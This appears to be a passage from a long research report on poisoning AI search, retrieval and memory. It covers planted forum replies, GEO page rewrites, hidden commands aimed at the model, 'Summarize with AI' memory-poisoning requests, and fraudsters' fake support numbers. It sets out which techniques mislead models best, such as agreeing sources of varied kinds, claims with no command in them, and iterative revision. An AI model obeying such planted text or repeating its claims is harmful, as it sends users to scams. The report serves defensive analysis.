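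The last defence compares the finished report with a clean one to look for traces of the attack, but it found none. On a measure of similarity in meaning, Co-STORM's attacked reports scored 0.86 against clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions from the same cluster scored 0.72 against each other. Part of this gap is expected because reports on the same question should be more alike, so comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. Even then, the attack would be hard to detect, because it changes only a sentence or two in a long report and barely affects overall similarity. A more promising check would look at individual recommendations and flag any product whose only source is a single forum post.

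### A small model and a simulated web

GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the reports in the main experiments, was already old and fairly small when the study appeared. Newer models don't reliably do better. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models on shopping questions, using a corpus with planted pages about nonexistent brands. Once exposed, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended one of these brands in 30–52% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 33–48%, depending on how elaborate the false evidence was. These rates are close to WARP's 38–51%, even though a recommendation is a stricter measure than a mention. But the attacker in that study could publish whole pages that supported each other, so the models faced more persuasive evidence than a single forum reply.

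Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. Attack success rates ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% against Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. When they changed only the search preview and left the page neutral, the attack succeeded in about 1% of cases on average. WARP's short texts succeeded much more often, perhaps because the agents in that study couldn't open the Reddit threads and saw only the previews.

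WARP doesn't include attacks on commercial agents, because the researchers couldn't place GeoStorm between OpenAI's or Google's agent and its search engine, which both run on the company's own servers. Gemini tends to cite the same UGC pages, which suggests that it would often read an edited page, but this doesn't show whether it would repeat the false claim.

The simulation also skips the first two of Halden's five steps, since GeoStorm's planted text doesn't have to get past moderators or be crawled. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has sophisticated systems against inauthentic content. How often those systems would catch a 13-word recommendation is unknown.

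For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles about invented, low-risk subjects on real websites and asked ten AI search services about them every day. Eight of the ten cited an article about a made-up concept within a week, with delays ranging from one day to more than five. After the researchers deleted all the articles on day 11, several services kept citing them, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still doing so when the test ended on day 15. A moderator who removes a planted post after a week may therefore be too late to protect some readers, and the removal will not immediately protect the rest.

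Their results also confirm that citation rates are a poor measure of how often AI search repeats a source's claims. Once Google's AI search had started citing the posts about the made-up concept, it cited them in 45% of its answers but repeated their distinctive claims in only 6%. For Grok, the figures were 94% and 53%.

None of this settles how WARP would do on Reddit. Liu and colleagues published new articles on other sites rather than replies in popular threads. When they tested how easily a new account could post on 22 platforms, they rated Reddit among the harder ones, because many communities require a record of well-received posts and are strict about deleting new users' contributions. The popular threads that are worth editing probably also have more moderators and readers watching them than obscure ones do, so an edit there may not last as long.

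### What this means for customer-service questions

The Xfinity and Amazon customer-service clusters contain 55 of the 176 questions in the WARP test, including requests for each company's customer-service phone number. These clusters had the most recurring threads in STORM. Once exposed to the planted text, the three agents named the invented service in 41–62% of the reports on Xfinity and 29–50% of those on Amazon.

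But the study did not test a false support number. The instructions for writing the planted texts ruled out impersonating customer support or a real company, so CancelEase appeared as an independent service that helps people cancel. Nothing in the honest sources contradicts the existence of such a service, and an agent can add it to a correct answer. A false number for Xfinity would conflict with the real one, which appears on official pages and probably in the model's training data, so agents might mention it less often than they mentioned CancelEase. The CancelEase rates are a better guide to something like the "repair tool" in the reply on Halden's forum, which is also presented as extra help.

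Halden's customers may ask a research agent about the red light instead of Halden's own bot. The agent might read a Reddit thread that Halden doesn't moderate, and Halden would have no logs in which to see that anything had gone wrong. Publishing an official notice could still help by giving the agent a source that contradicts the planted claim.

Halden's bot is less exposed to this method. WARP works best when an agent reads a whole retrieved page, because a new reply then benefits from the thread's popularity. Halden's bot retrieves passages, so a reply has to score well by itself. OmniThink, which also selects passages, had the lowest mention rate of the three in both the preview and full-thread tests, though the attack still worked on it 18% of the time with full threads.

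Halden can also use the real customer questions in the bot's logs to calculate recurrence scores for its own forum. If a few threads supply most of the retrieved replies, an employee could check every new post in those threads before the crawler copies it. The attacker would have to guess which threads they are, or post in many and risk attracting attention.

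## Web pages written to steer a model's recommendation

WARP's planted texts recommended services that don't exist. Real companies also want chatbots to recommend them, and they can rewrite their own pages as often as they like without a moderator's approval. Much of the evidence on which wording sways a model therefore comes from research on marketing, which scammers can also use.

### Nine ways to rewrite a page

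Generative engine optimization began as advice for website owners. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, took the top five Google results for each of 1,000 questions, picked one page at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine different ways. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer from the five pages, with citations. The researchers measured how much of the answer cited the chosen page $c$:

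$$\mathrm{Imp}(c,r)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|\,e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s\in S_r}|s|}$$

Here $S_r$ is the set of sentences in the answer $r$, $S_c$ is the subset that cites the page, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence, $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is its position and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. The exponential gives early sentences more weight, so in a ten-sentence answer a word in the last sentence counts about 40% as much as a word in the first. The researchers scaled the five pages' scores to total 100, so the average is 20.

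| Change to the page | Score | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | +41% |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | +31% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | +28% |
| Citations added | 24.6 | +27% |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Unusual words added | 20.5 | +6% |
| Keywords from the question added | 17.7 | −8% |

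Adding keywords, an old search-spam trick, made the page less visible. This is consistent with PoisonedRAG, where copying the question was very useful, mainly because it helped get the text retrieved. In this experiment, all five pages had already been retrieved, so only the model's use of them could change.

The statistics the rewriting model added weren't necessarily real. In one of the paper's examples, the model inserted a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots into a passage that had given no figure.

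Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115% more visible, while the top page became 30% less visible. They see this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones, but it would equally help an attacker whose page had only just made the top five.

The researchers then tried some of the changes on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. Adding quotations raised the score by 21% and adding statistics raised it by 9%, while adding keywords again lowered it.

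### When every seller attacks

A page can appear in a model's answer without being recommended. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested recommendations on two live products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 pages on their own domain about invented cameras, books and news outlets, and asked the search engines to recommend something from that domain. This kept the fake products out of other people's results, but it also meant the pages didn't have to rank well to reach the model.

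Some of the pages contained a command, hidden from visitors, telling the model to mention only that page's product. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras. When one camera's page contained the command, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. When an invented camera competed with cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the command raised its recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, about the same as the real cameras' 58%.

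One test did use an ordinary search. The researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page that called the page the only reliable source about their work. The footnote affected both search engines' answers about the laboratory, and they often didn't cite its main website, which was the top search result.

Nestaas and colleagues then had four products compete and varied how many of them attacked. A seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but once attacks were common, every seller did worse than if nobody had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Claude 3 Opus, which they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. The invented numbers below show how many of 100 customers would get a recommendation for each of two sellers, A and B.

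| | B is honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A attacks | A 70, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If seller B is honest, seller A gets 70 customers by attacking and 50 by staying honest. If B attacks, A gets 30 by attacking and 20 by staying honest. B faces the same choice, so both attack and end up with 30 each, and the other 40 customers get no recommendation. Both sellers could do better by agreeing not to attack, at least if each could check that the other was complying. A fraudster has no reason to join such an agreement, because they don't need customers to trust the search engine next year.

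A page can also carry a command that promotes a different page. In a test with invented news sites, this worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% for commands that promoted their own page. When it worked, Bing didn't mention the page with the command 80% of the time, so someone who checked the sources in the answer would not have found it.

### Promoting the least recommended product

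Nestaas and colleagues wrote their injected commands by hand, but Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They collected real manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories, then gave a model all eight pages from a category and asked it for recommendations. The product mentioned first scored 8 points, the next scored 7, and so on, while any product left out scored 0.

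They then tried to promote the product with the lowest average score in each group. A second model wrote several commands to inject, tested them and wrote variations on the most successful ones. The average gain was 3.4 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B, which was 96% of the largest possible gain for Llama. Commands developed against GPT-4 Turbo also worked on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that fetched the altered pages from the web, with an average gain of 2.9 points.

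Another experiment swapped brand and product names between pages to separate the effect of the name from that of the text. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the name and very little on what the page said about the product. Injected commands still shifted its rankings by 5 points, so a model that is barely influenced by product descriptions may still be easy to steer with commands. Pfrommer and colleagues suspected that stronger models might be even easier to manipulate because they attend more closely to retrieved pages.

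### Newer models resist commands better than false evidence

That prediction has mostly turned out wrong for injected commands. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. They used 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and tried to get the models to recommend an invented or unsuitable product. In every case, the attacker's pages replaced the first search result or the first three.

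| What the attacker's pages contained | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command to the model | 0.3% | 2% |
| A hidden false statement | 2.4% | 18% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 73% |
| A false authority and two pages citing it | 37.2% | 75% |

The attacks in the first two rows hide text in the same places, so the difference in their results comes from the wording. Gemini 3 Flash almost never obeyed a hidden command, but it accepted 18% of the hidden statements. Safety training teaches models to distrust commands in web pages, and these false statements contain no commands.

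Agreement between sources mattered more than repetition. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three when the sources looked different from one another. Adding copies of the same source made almost no difference.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, found a similar pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They saved the pages that each model found for questions about restaurants, hotels and tours. An attacking model then edited one page to promote a business it already mentioned, and the tested model answered from the same set of pages with that edit included. The attacking model could revise its edit up to 20 times after seeing the answer. Among edits to the visible text, plain claims about the ranking put the business in first place in 10 of 12 trials, and commands to the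 model did so in 2 of 12. Without an edit, the business never came first in 160 attempts.

These results look worse for Claude than those of Chen and colleagues, who never got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend the attacker's product. Caville and colleagues had easier conditions, since they promoted real businesses and could keep trying. Across their 23 techniques, no first attempt on Sonnet 5 succeeded, but 26% of the trials succeeded within 20 attempts. A test with one attempt per question can therefore make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

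In the most recent study, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (November 2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues published one original page and five rewrites for each of 80 invented brands, all describing a product with the same specifications. One rewriting method, CORE, repeatedly revises its text based on how the text ranks. Its page came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT with GPT-6, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini 3.6, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Adding statistics, the second-best method in the 2023 experiment, put a page first only 5–11% of the time in this comparison.

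Claude Sonnet 5.5 did nearly the reverse, putting the original page first for 45% of the brands and ranking CORE's page 5.6 out of 6 on average. Kong and colleagues don't establish why, and the comparison isn't exact because Claude received the text directly instead of opening the pages.

The ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini figures also need some caution. The researchers supplied the page addresses, so the models didn't have to find the pages, and CORE had used feedback from ChatGPT to improve its text. The order of the links also mattered a lot. At equal prices, CORE won 83% of the time on Gemini with shuffled links, but only 24% in one fixed order and 29% in the reverse order. Shuffling alone seems unlikely to produce such a gap, so the size of CORE's lead on Gemini is uncertain.

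### One blog post about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He wrote it in 20 minutes, put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the false claim, though Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

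Germain's article needed no injected command because it directly answered the question and had no competition. The topic was a data void, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for it. Nestaas and colleagues' hidden text, by contrast, had to make the model favour one page over others that also answered the question.

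A rival's attempt suggests that the method gets harder once someone else has filled the void. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own article claiming the title, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named him. He thinks this was because several pages now repeated his claim, including his BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking a planted claim could help keep it in circulation, at least when the debunking repeats it in full.

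This was a journalist's demonstration with one main example, so it doesn't establish how often such posts work or whether a blog post could displace a well-documented fact. Germain thinks chatbots are reliable on questions where many sources agree, and less so on product recommendations, news and local businesses.

In the commercial version, a company publishes a list of the best products and ranks itself first. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT used such a list in about 44% of searches for the best of something. Lily Ray, a search-optimization expert, gave him the idea for his test and told him the practice was widespread. He found examples involving medical products and personal finance.

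### A button that changes the assistant's memory

Companies can also bias recommendations without putting anything in the corpus. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the user's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request tells the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favor the company in later conversations on other subjects.

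Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links from 60 days of email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Ready-made software for adding the buttons is freely available. Microsoft doesn't report how often the method works, and says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

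A forum reply planted in the corpus can reach every customer who asks about the red light, but it doesn't affect their other questions. A saved instruction affects only the person who clicked, though possibly on many topics and for months. Deleting pages from the corpus won't remove the instruction, so the user has to find and delete it in the assistant's memory.

The two can also combine. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust the comments and forums on it. If Halden added such a button to its help pages to promote its products, a customer's personal assistant might then give more weight to everything on Halden's site, including the attacker's reply.

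### Where marketing ends

Researchers and companies disagree about how much of this is abuse. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their changes as non-adversarial and hope they will help small publishers. Microsoft calls the hidden memory requests poisoning, even though legitimate companies wrote them. In a statement to Phan Nay (2026) for *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots*, Google called the whole problem a continuing cat-and-mouse game and said it had already acted against keyword stuffing and low-quality lists that promote particular brands.

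Edward Sturm, a search-optimization consultant who calls himself "white hat", gave Phan Nay a more borderline example. An author paid about $80 for a press release that called his new book a bestseller. Hundreds of sites, including the Associated Press and Yahoo, republished it, and AI Overviews then recommended the book to someone searching for bestsellers on the subject. Boastful press releases are ordinary marketing, but a model may mistake hundreds of copies of one boast for independent confirmation. The copies are close to the agreeing sources that worked so well for Chen and colleagues.

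Sturm is more worried about the memory requests, partly because people can make them anonymously. He thinks most marketers only want customers to see their products, and that the risk of defamation suits or removal from search results keeps them from spreading outright lies. Those risks may restrain a company with a name and an address, but they would do little to deter a fraudster with a throwaway forum account. Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies disinformation at Simon Fraser University, expects others to use the same loopholes against vulnerable groups. He thinks it is impossible to close them all and wants users to check several sources. Germain objects that users rarely click on the links.

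Security researchers also have trouble distinguishing helpful optimization from manipulation. Nestaas and colleagues note that traditional search optimization encourages site owners to match their text to what people search for, and that models are particularly swayed by such text. To tell the two apart, a search company might have to judge whether the text is true.

Kong and colleagues tried a limited version of this by flagging numbers that the product's specifications didn't support. They flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics, because that method's instructions allowed made-up figures, but only one of the 80 from CORE, a method designed to win rankings. Moving the flagged pages to the bottom of the rankings removed a competitor to CORE and raised its share of first places on ChatGPT from 83% to 86%.

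Every seller wants to be recommended, so that wish is a poor test of abuse. It seems more useful to ask whether a claim is false, and whether the page gives the model something it hides from the reader. An accurate quotation passes both tests, however much it helps the seller. Germain's article makes a false claim, and the camera commands are hidden from the reader. The company that puts itself at the top of its own list is harder to judge. "Best" is an opinion, and readers of the page can see who wrote it, but readers of the chatbot's answer often can't.

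Similarly, the owner of a real repair shop might answer customers' questions well on Halden's forum and mention the shop each time. Moderators could reasonably allow this, but Halden may not want its bot to repeat the recommendation under Halden's logo.

### Which text would work on the support bot

An injected command would probably be a poor choice for Halden's attacker. Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages reached the model, so their rates correspond to the fourth of Halden's five steps, the chance that the bot repeats the advice. Replacing the invented 0.5 with their 0.3% for hidden commands gives

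$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.003 \times 0.1 \approx 0.4$$

expected victims instead of 60. With the 14.2% for a single page posing as an institution, the number is 17. A visible command would also look strange to a moderator, so it might not even stay up long enough to be crawled.

The attacker would do better to state plainly that a particular tool or phone number fixed the red light. The models in the test could usually compare the false page with good search results, so the 14.2% is probably too low for the first days after a bad update, when the question is close to a data void. Consumer technology was also one of the models' two worst subjects.

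Several accounts that seem to agree could be more convincing than one. But Chen and colleagues' most successful sources looked like different kinds of site, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum. Three replies in one thread are less varied, so their effect may be closer to that of repeating a single source.

No official page contradicts the repair tool, just as none contradicted CancelEase in the WARP test, and this gives it an advantage over a false support number. But a tool from an unknown company has no reputation, and Pfrommer and colleagues found that some models rely heavily on familiar names. A false number presented as Halden's own has the benefit of the company's name. Halden can make a false number much harder to plant by always including its real number in the bot's instructions, but that would not help against the repair tool.

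Caville and colleagues needed repeated revision to succeed against Sonnet 5, and that process would be slow here. Their attacker saw the effect of each edit at once, but Halden's attacker has to wait for the next crawl. With a weekly crawl, 20 attempts would take about five months, by which time Halden should have fixed the fault. An attacker could get feedback sooner from a chatbot that searches the live web.

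Because of these differences, a bot that readily repeats false advice could still get a nearly perfect score on a test made up of injected commands. Halden would learn more by adding harmless false statements, written the way customers write, to a private copy of the index and counting how often the bot repeats them.

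## Fake customer-service numbers in AI answers

The WARP researchers ruled out impersonating a real company's support line, so their study couldn't show whether an AI system would pass on a false number. Since 2025, journalists and security firms have caught several systems doing so, including Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Perplexity. Fraudsters write in many places that their number belongs to a well-known company, and some AI systems repeat the claim even without injected commands.

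### From search results to AI answers

The fraud is older than AI search. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, described apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in a prominent box of Google's ordinary results. Ovide could still see them 24 hours after telling Google. Ovide also reported an experiment in which the search analyst Mike Blumenthal and collaborators tried to change the phone number on a Google business listing that Blumenthal controlled. The false number appeared in Google's results on the third attempt.

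Fraudsters were already using forums to spread fake support numbers. According to IT Brew's *Bad actors are masquerading as customer service reps to steal consumer data* (2024), they put a false number for the password manager LastPass into five-star reviews of its browser extension. The same number appeared in other extensions' reviews, on company forums and on Reddit, as the support line for Roku, PayPal, Netflix and Verizon. After LastPass warned its customers, the fraudsters switched to a different number. IT Brew also mentions a second-hand account from a social media user whose partner reportedly got a false United Airlines number from Google's AI summary.

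In August 2025, The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* described a better-documented case. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's number in its app, so he called one that Google's AI Overview had highlighted. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points and had good explanations for the fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two more charges appeared the next day, and he cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

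The newspaper's reporter and Blumenthal then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for both Disney's cruises and Princess, another cruise line. The shared number is unlikely to be an innocent mistake, such as an outdated listing.

Google replied that its results direct people to official information for common types of searches, and that it was working on "rarer queries like these". Rivlin's search for a large cruise company's customer-service number does not sound rare, however. Distinguishing between common and rare queries does make sense in principle, because a question that few people ask is closer to a data void.

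### Aurascape's airline numbers

In December 2025, Aurascape, which sells software for controlling how companies use AI, reported that an AI assistant had given a fraudulent call center's number as the official Emirates reservations line. Gizmodo identifies the assistant as Perplexity. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews gave several false numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions.

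The fraudsters planted their texts in PDFs and web pages on hacked government and university sites, and in WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo explains that many repeated the wording of likely questions and answered them in short question-and-answer lists that named the airline and the number several times. PoisonedRAG's planted texts combine a question and an answer in the same way. The fraudsters may simply have found this format by trial and error, since search spammers have long copied people's queries.

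Aurascape's belief that this was the first real campaign of its kind is doubtful, because ZeroFox, another security firm, had described much the same thing by August 2025. ZeroFox found false contact details on university sites. The fraudsters then reposted these details on unrelated forums and in long lists of links, probably to get search engines to index them. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a related campaign against users of payment apps, in which an AI summary recommended a false Apple Pay support line.

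After Aurascape's report, Gizmodo tried to get a fake customer-service number from Perplexity and failed. The chatbot's answer gave no number for Emirates, noted that the ones online conflicted, and directed the reporter to the airline's website. Perplexity may have changed something after the report, or its answers may vary. Giving no number is safer than guessing, but the customer still has to find the right one.

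In some of Aurascape's tests, the assistant gave the correct number but had also drawn on pages containing false ones. These cases, which are exposure without success in the terms used for WARP, show that planted texts reach the model more often than the false answers alone would suggest. Qi Deng, who led the research, concluded that it was only a matter of time before more of these sources affected the answers. That doesn't follow, because the cases could equally mean that the model can often tell the official number from the others.

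### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026, the security firm Vigilance Security described a larger operation it called Dark Sourcery. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that the firm's detection system found active attacks using the names of 374 well-known brands. Most were airlines, travel platforms and banks, such as Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and university sites and on social media. Some disguised the phone number in ways a language model could still read, so a moderator searching only for the plain digits would miss those posts.

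The planted texts also included false sign-in links and supposed software updates, according to *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, which puts the total at tens of thousands of pages. The Italian technology site ilSoftware.it mentions a false support line for HP printers, which is close to Halden's situation.

The researchers called some of the numbers. According to Kurir, the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Globes reports that the call centers sounded professional and offered to do ordinary tasks at prices far above the official ones. A customer who pays three times the proper fee to change a flight, and gets the change, may never realise that it was a fraud.

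As ilSoftware.it points out, the 374 is the firm's own count, not an independent survey of the web. It also appears to count brands whose names the attackers used rather than brands for which a chatbot gave a false number, so a planted post that no retriever returned could still add a brand to the list. The figure measures attempts and gives little indication of how many got past the second of Halden's five steps.

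It's unclear whether Dark Sourcery is one operation. Globes refers to hacker groups in the plural, so the name may cover several gangs that use the same method.

### Many copies that look like agreement

According to ilSoftware.it, Ariel Simon, Vigilance Security's vice-president of research, told the trade publication Dark Reading that the attackers combined sites that seem authoritative, such as those of universities and public institutions, with forums, social networks and reviews. A model that retrieves one passage of each kind gets the same phone number from several different sources.

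Agreement is normally good evidence because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that any one page has a 30% chance of giving the wrong number, independently of the others. Four pages are then all wrong with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, and all right with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If all four give the same number, the chance that it is wrong is at most

$$\frac{0.3^4}{0.3^4+0.7^4} \approx 3\%$$

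The chance that the number is wrong is even lower if pages with wrong numbers would often list different ones. But if one person wrote all four pages, they are all right or all wrong, so the chance is still 30%. The model would need information about who wrote the pages to determine which figure applies, and the text of a passage rarely includes it.

The tests by Chen and colleagues fit this explanation, since agreeing sources of different kinds misled Gemini 3 Flash far more often than copies of a single source did. The fraudsters' campaign, spread over university sites, review sites and forums, resembles the more successful attack. But nobody outside the AI companies can test the explanation on the fraudsters' posts by removing half the copies and seeing whether the answer changes.

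The choice of host probably matters, as well as the number of copies. ZeroFox says models such as Gemini and Copilot score sources partly by domain and tend to rate government and university addresses as more trustworthy. The search engine may do most of this scoring before the model receives any results.

The Points Guy's *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* (2026) describes how its consumer advocate, Michelle Couch-Friedman, asked Google dozens of questions about refunds and flight changes and found Rutgers University among the top results for nearly all of them. Fraudsters had uploaded hundreds of documents to the university's site. Anyone who opened one would probably have recognised it as spam, but someone reading only the AI answer would have no reason to open it.

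Fraudsters can be easier to detect when they reuse numbers. In Rivlin's case, a single number appeared as the support line of several cruise companies, and in Aurascape's tests, a single number appeared as that of two competing airlines. A search company could flag any number that appears on the web as the official line of unrelated firms. A person would have to check the flagged numbers, because some call centers legitimately serve several companies. Fraudsters could also respond by renting more numbers.

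### Deleted posts that stay in the answers

A deleted page can stay in a search engine's index, just as a deleted reply can stay in Halden's. Halden can delete the copy from its own index, but a university that deletes a planted PDF has to wait for Google's crawler to return or ask Google to update its index.

Couch-Friedman encountered this problem in October 2026 while investigating a fraud against Marcia Hannon, who was travelling to Geneva with five other people in their 70s and 80s. Google's AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, recommended fraudulent call centers in response to searches about Swiss International Air Lines. One answer cited a page at the University of California, Merced, and another cited a page at a fertility clinic. Both sites had already removed the pages. The Points Guy says such results can remain for days or weeks unless somebody reports them.

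Administrators may also take a long time to notice the pages. Google linked to the Rutgers documents but the university's own pages did not, so staff browsing the site would not have found them. The university's press office was sceptical at first, and the IT department found the files only after Couch-Friedman sent the URLs.

Public archives such as archive.org may prolong the problem because they save pages under new addresses, so deleting the original doesn't affect the copy. Globes reports that AI systems still get false numbers from these copies. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for search indexes, where Couch-Friedman saw an answer citing a page that no longer existed.

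Old copies limit how much faster moderation can achieve. Suppose that fraudsters publish 2,000 posts a day, that sites delete each post after three days, and that an indexed copy survives for another seven. The number of posts and leftover copies that an AI system could find at any time is

$$2{,}000 \times (3 + 7) = 20{,}000$$

If sites deleted every post after one day instead of three, the number would fall only to 16,000, assuming the crawler had already copied them all. Shortening the seven-day period would help more, but only the search company can do that.

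### What Google, OpenAI and the brands replied

Vigilance Security's researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside its vulnerability reward programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were not reproducible. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), citing the magazine Israel Defense, explains that the results could not be repeated consistently because language models' answers vary.

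Google handles planted pages as spam rather than as a security vulnerability. This is defensible because the software worked as designed, there is no faulty line of code to repair, and a programme that paid for every false AI answer would have no obvious limit. But spam removal mostly deals with pages after they are published. If the system treats repetition as confirmation, new pages will exploit the same weakness. Classifying it as a vulnerability might bring it to the engineers who could change the design.

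OpenAI's reason is weaker. Suppose a chatbot gives a false number in 2% of its answers to some question. An employee who asks it 20 times has a chance of

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

of never seeing the false number, and could honestly report that the problem doesn't reproduce. If 100,000 customers ask the same question, about 2,000 of them still get the false number. Globes says the researchers had supplied documented evidence of active scams. For a system whose answers vary, it would make more sense to ask for a rate, such as three false numbers in 200 attempts, along with the date and the sources cited. OpenAI could also have checked whether the planted pages were in the material that ChatGPT retrieves, which varies less than the wording of its answers.

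Most of the brands the researchers contacted replied that nobody had breached their internal systems, so the problem was neither their responsibility nor something they could fix. They were presumably right that there was no breach, and a bank can't delete a PDF from a university's website or control what Gemini retrieves. Dan Lasker, one of the researchers, objects that companies spend billions protecting their servers while customers lose money to a fraud that doesn't involve those servers.

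Companies can at least make the real number easier to find. Hannon first called the number printed on the tickets, which no longer worked, and then waited more than an hour in the airline's online chat without moving up the queue. Only after that did Hannon search Google and call the fake number, where the false agent answered at once. Royal Caribbean told The Washington Post that it shows its number on its websites, apps and invoices, but Rivlin had looked in the app and not found it.

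Lily Ray, a search-optimization expert, argues that Google shouldn't show AI Overviews when people search for a business's phone number. She and Blumenthal both want Google to take these numbers only from its databases of verified business information. Blumenthal's experiment suggests that those databases also need better protection, since the false number got into Google's business listings on the third try.

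Google has given no sign of adopting Ray's proposal. ABP Live's *Google’s AI Search Is Accidentally Helping Scammers* reports that Google told Wired its protections were "highly effective" and advised users to double-check numbers. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* reports that in October 2026, after Couch-Friedman's investigation, a spokesperson said Google was continuing to roll out updates to strengthen its spam systems. Neither statement included a failure rate. Couch-Friedman thinks Google is getting worse at detecting these frauds, but that impression comes largely from victims who write in for help, so it can't establish a trend.

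### Tracing a false number to a page

A false number in an answer doesn't show which page it came from. Hannon couldn't remember which website Google had shown with the number. Couch-Friedman found the hacked Merced page later, with new searches, so that page is a good example of where such numbers come from, but it may not be the source of Hannon's.

A chatbot can also confirm a scammer's phone number as genuine without any planted text. Willison (2024) describes a man who pasted a phone number into Meta's chatbot and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Willison calls the answer a total hallucination.

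If a phone number in a chatbot's answer matches one on planted pages, it almost certainly came from planted text, either through retrieval or through training. There are billions of possible ten-digit numbers, so one that a model made up would almost never match one that fraudsters had posted. The match doesn't show which page supplied the number, because the same number may be on hundreds of pages, and the link under the answer may lead to one that the model hardly used. The chatbot's operator could find out by removing pages from the retrieved set and asking again, but researchers outside the company can't.

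### Official warnings and the missing count of victims

There is no count of people who have lost money this way. Kurir says the number of Dark Sourcery's victims is unknown. Neither of the two best-documented cases ended in a large loss, because Rivlin got the charges reversed and American Express flagged Hannon's $4,500 charge before it went through. Couch-Friedman regularly hears from travellers who lost thousands of dollars after calling a number Google recommended, and says banks have become less willing to refund them.

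The FBI's figures don't fill the gap. FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* reports more than 22,300 complaints about AI-related scams that year, with losses of about $893 million. These scams include fake social media profiles and forged videos of public figures or relatives, and Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* says they span nearly every category of fraud. The average loss is about $40,000 per complaint, far more than Rivlin's $768, so other kinds of fraud probably account for most of the money. Someone who called a fake number may also not know that AI was involved, and so report an ordinary support scam.

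The FBI campaign covered in iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* told people to slow down and verify any urgent request. The article's warning about AI search comes from Aurascape, though the headline could give the impression that the FBI warned about AI-supplied numbers in particular.

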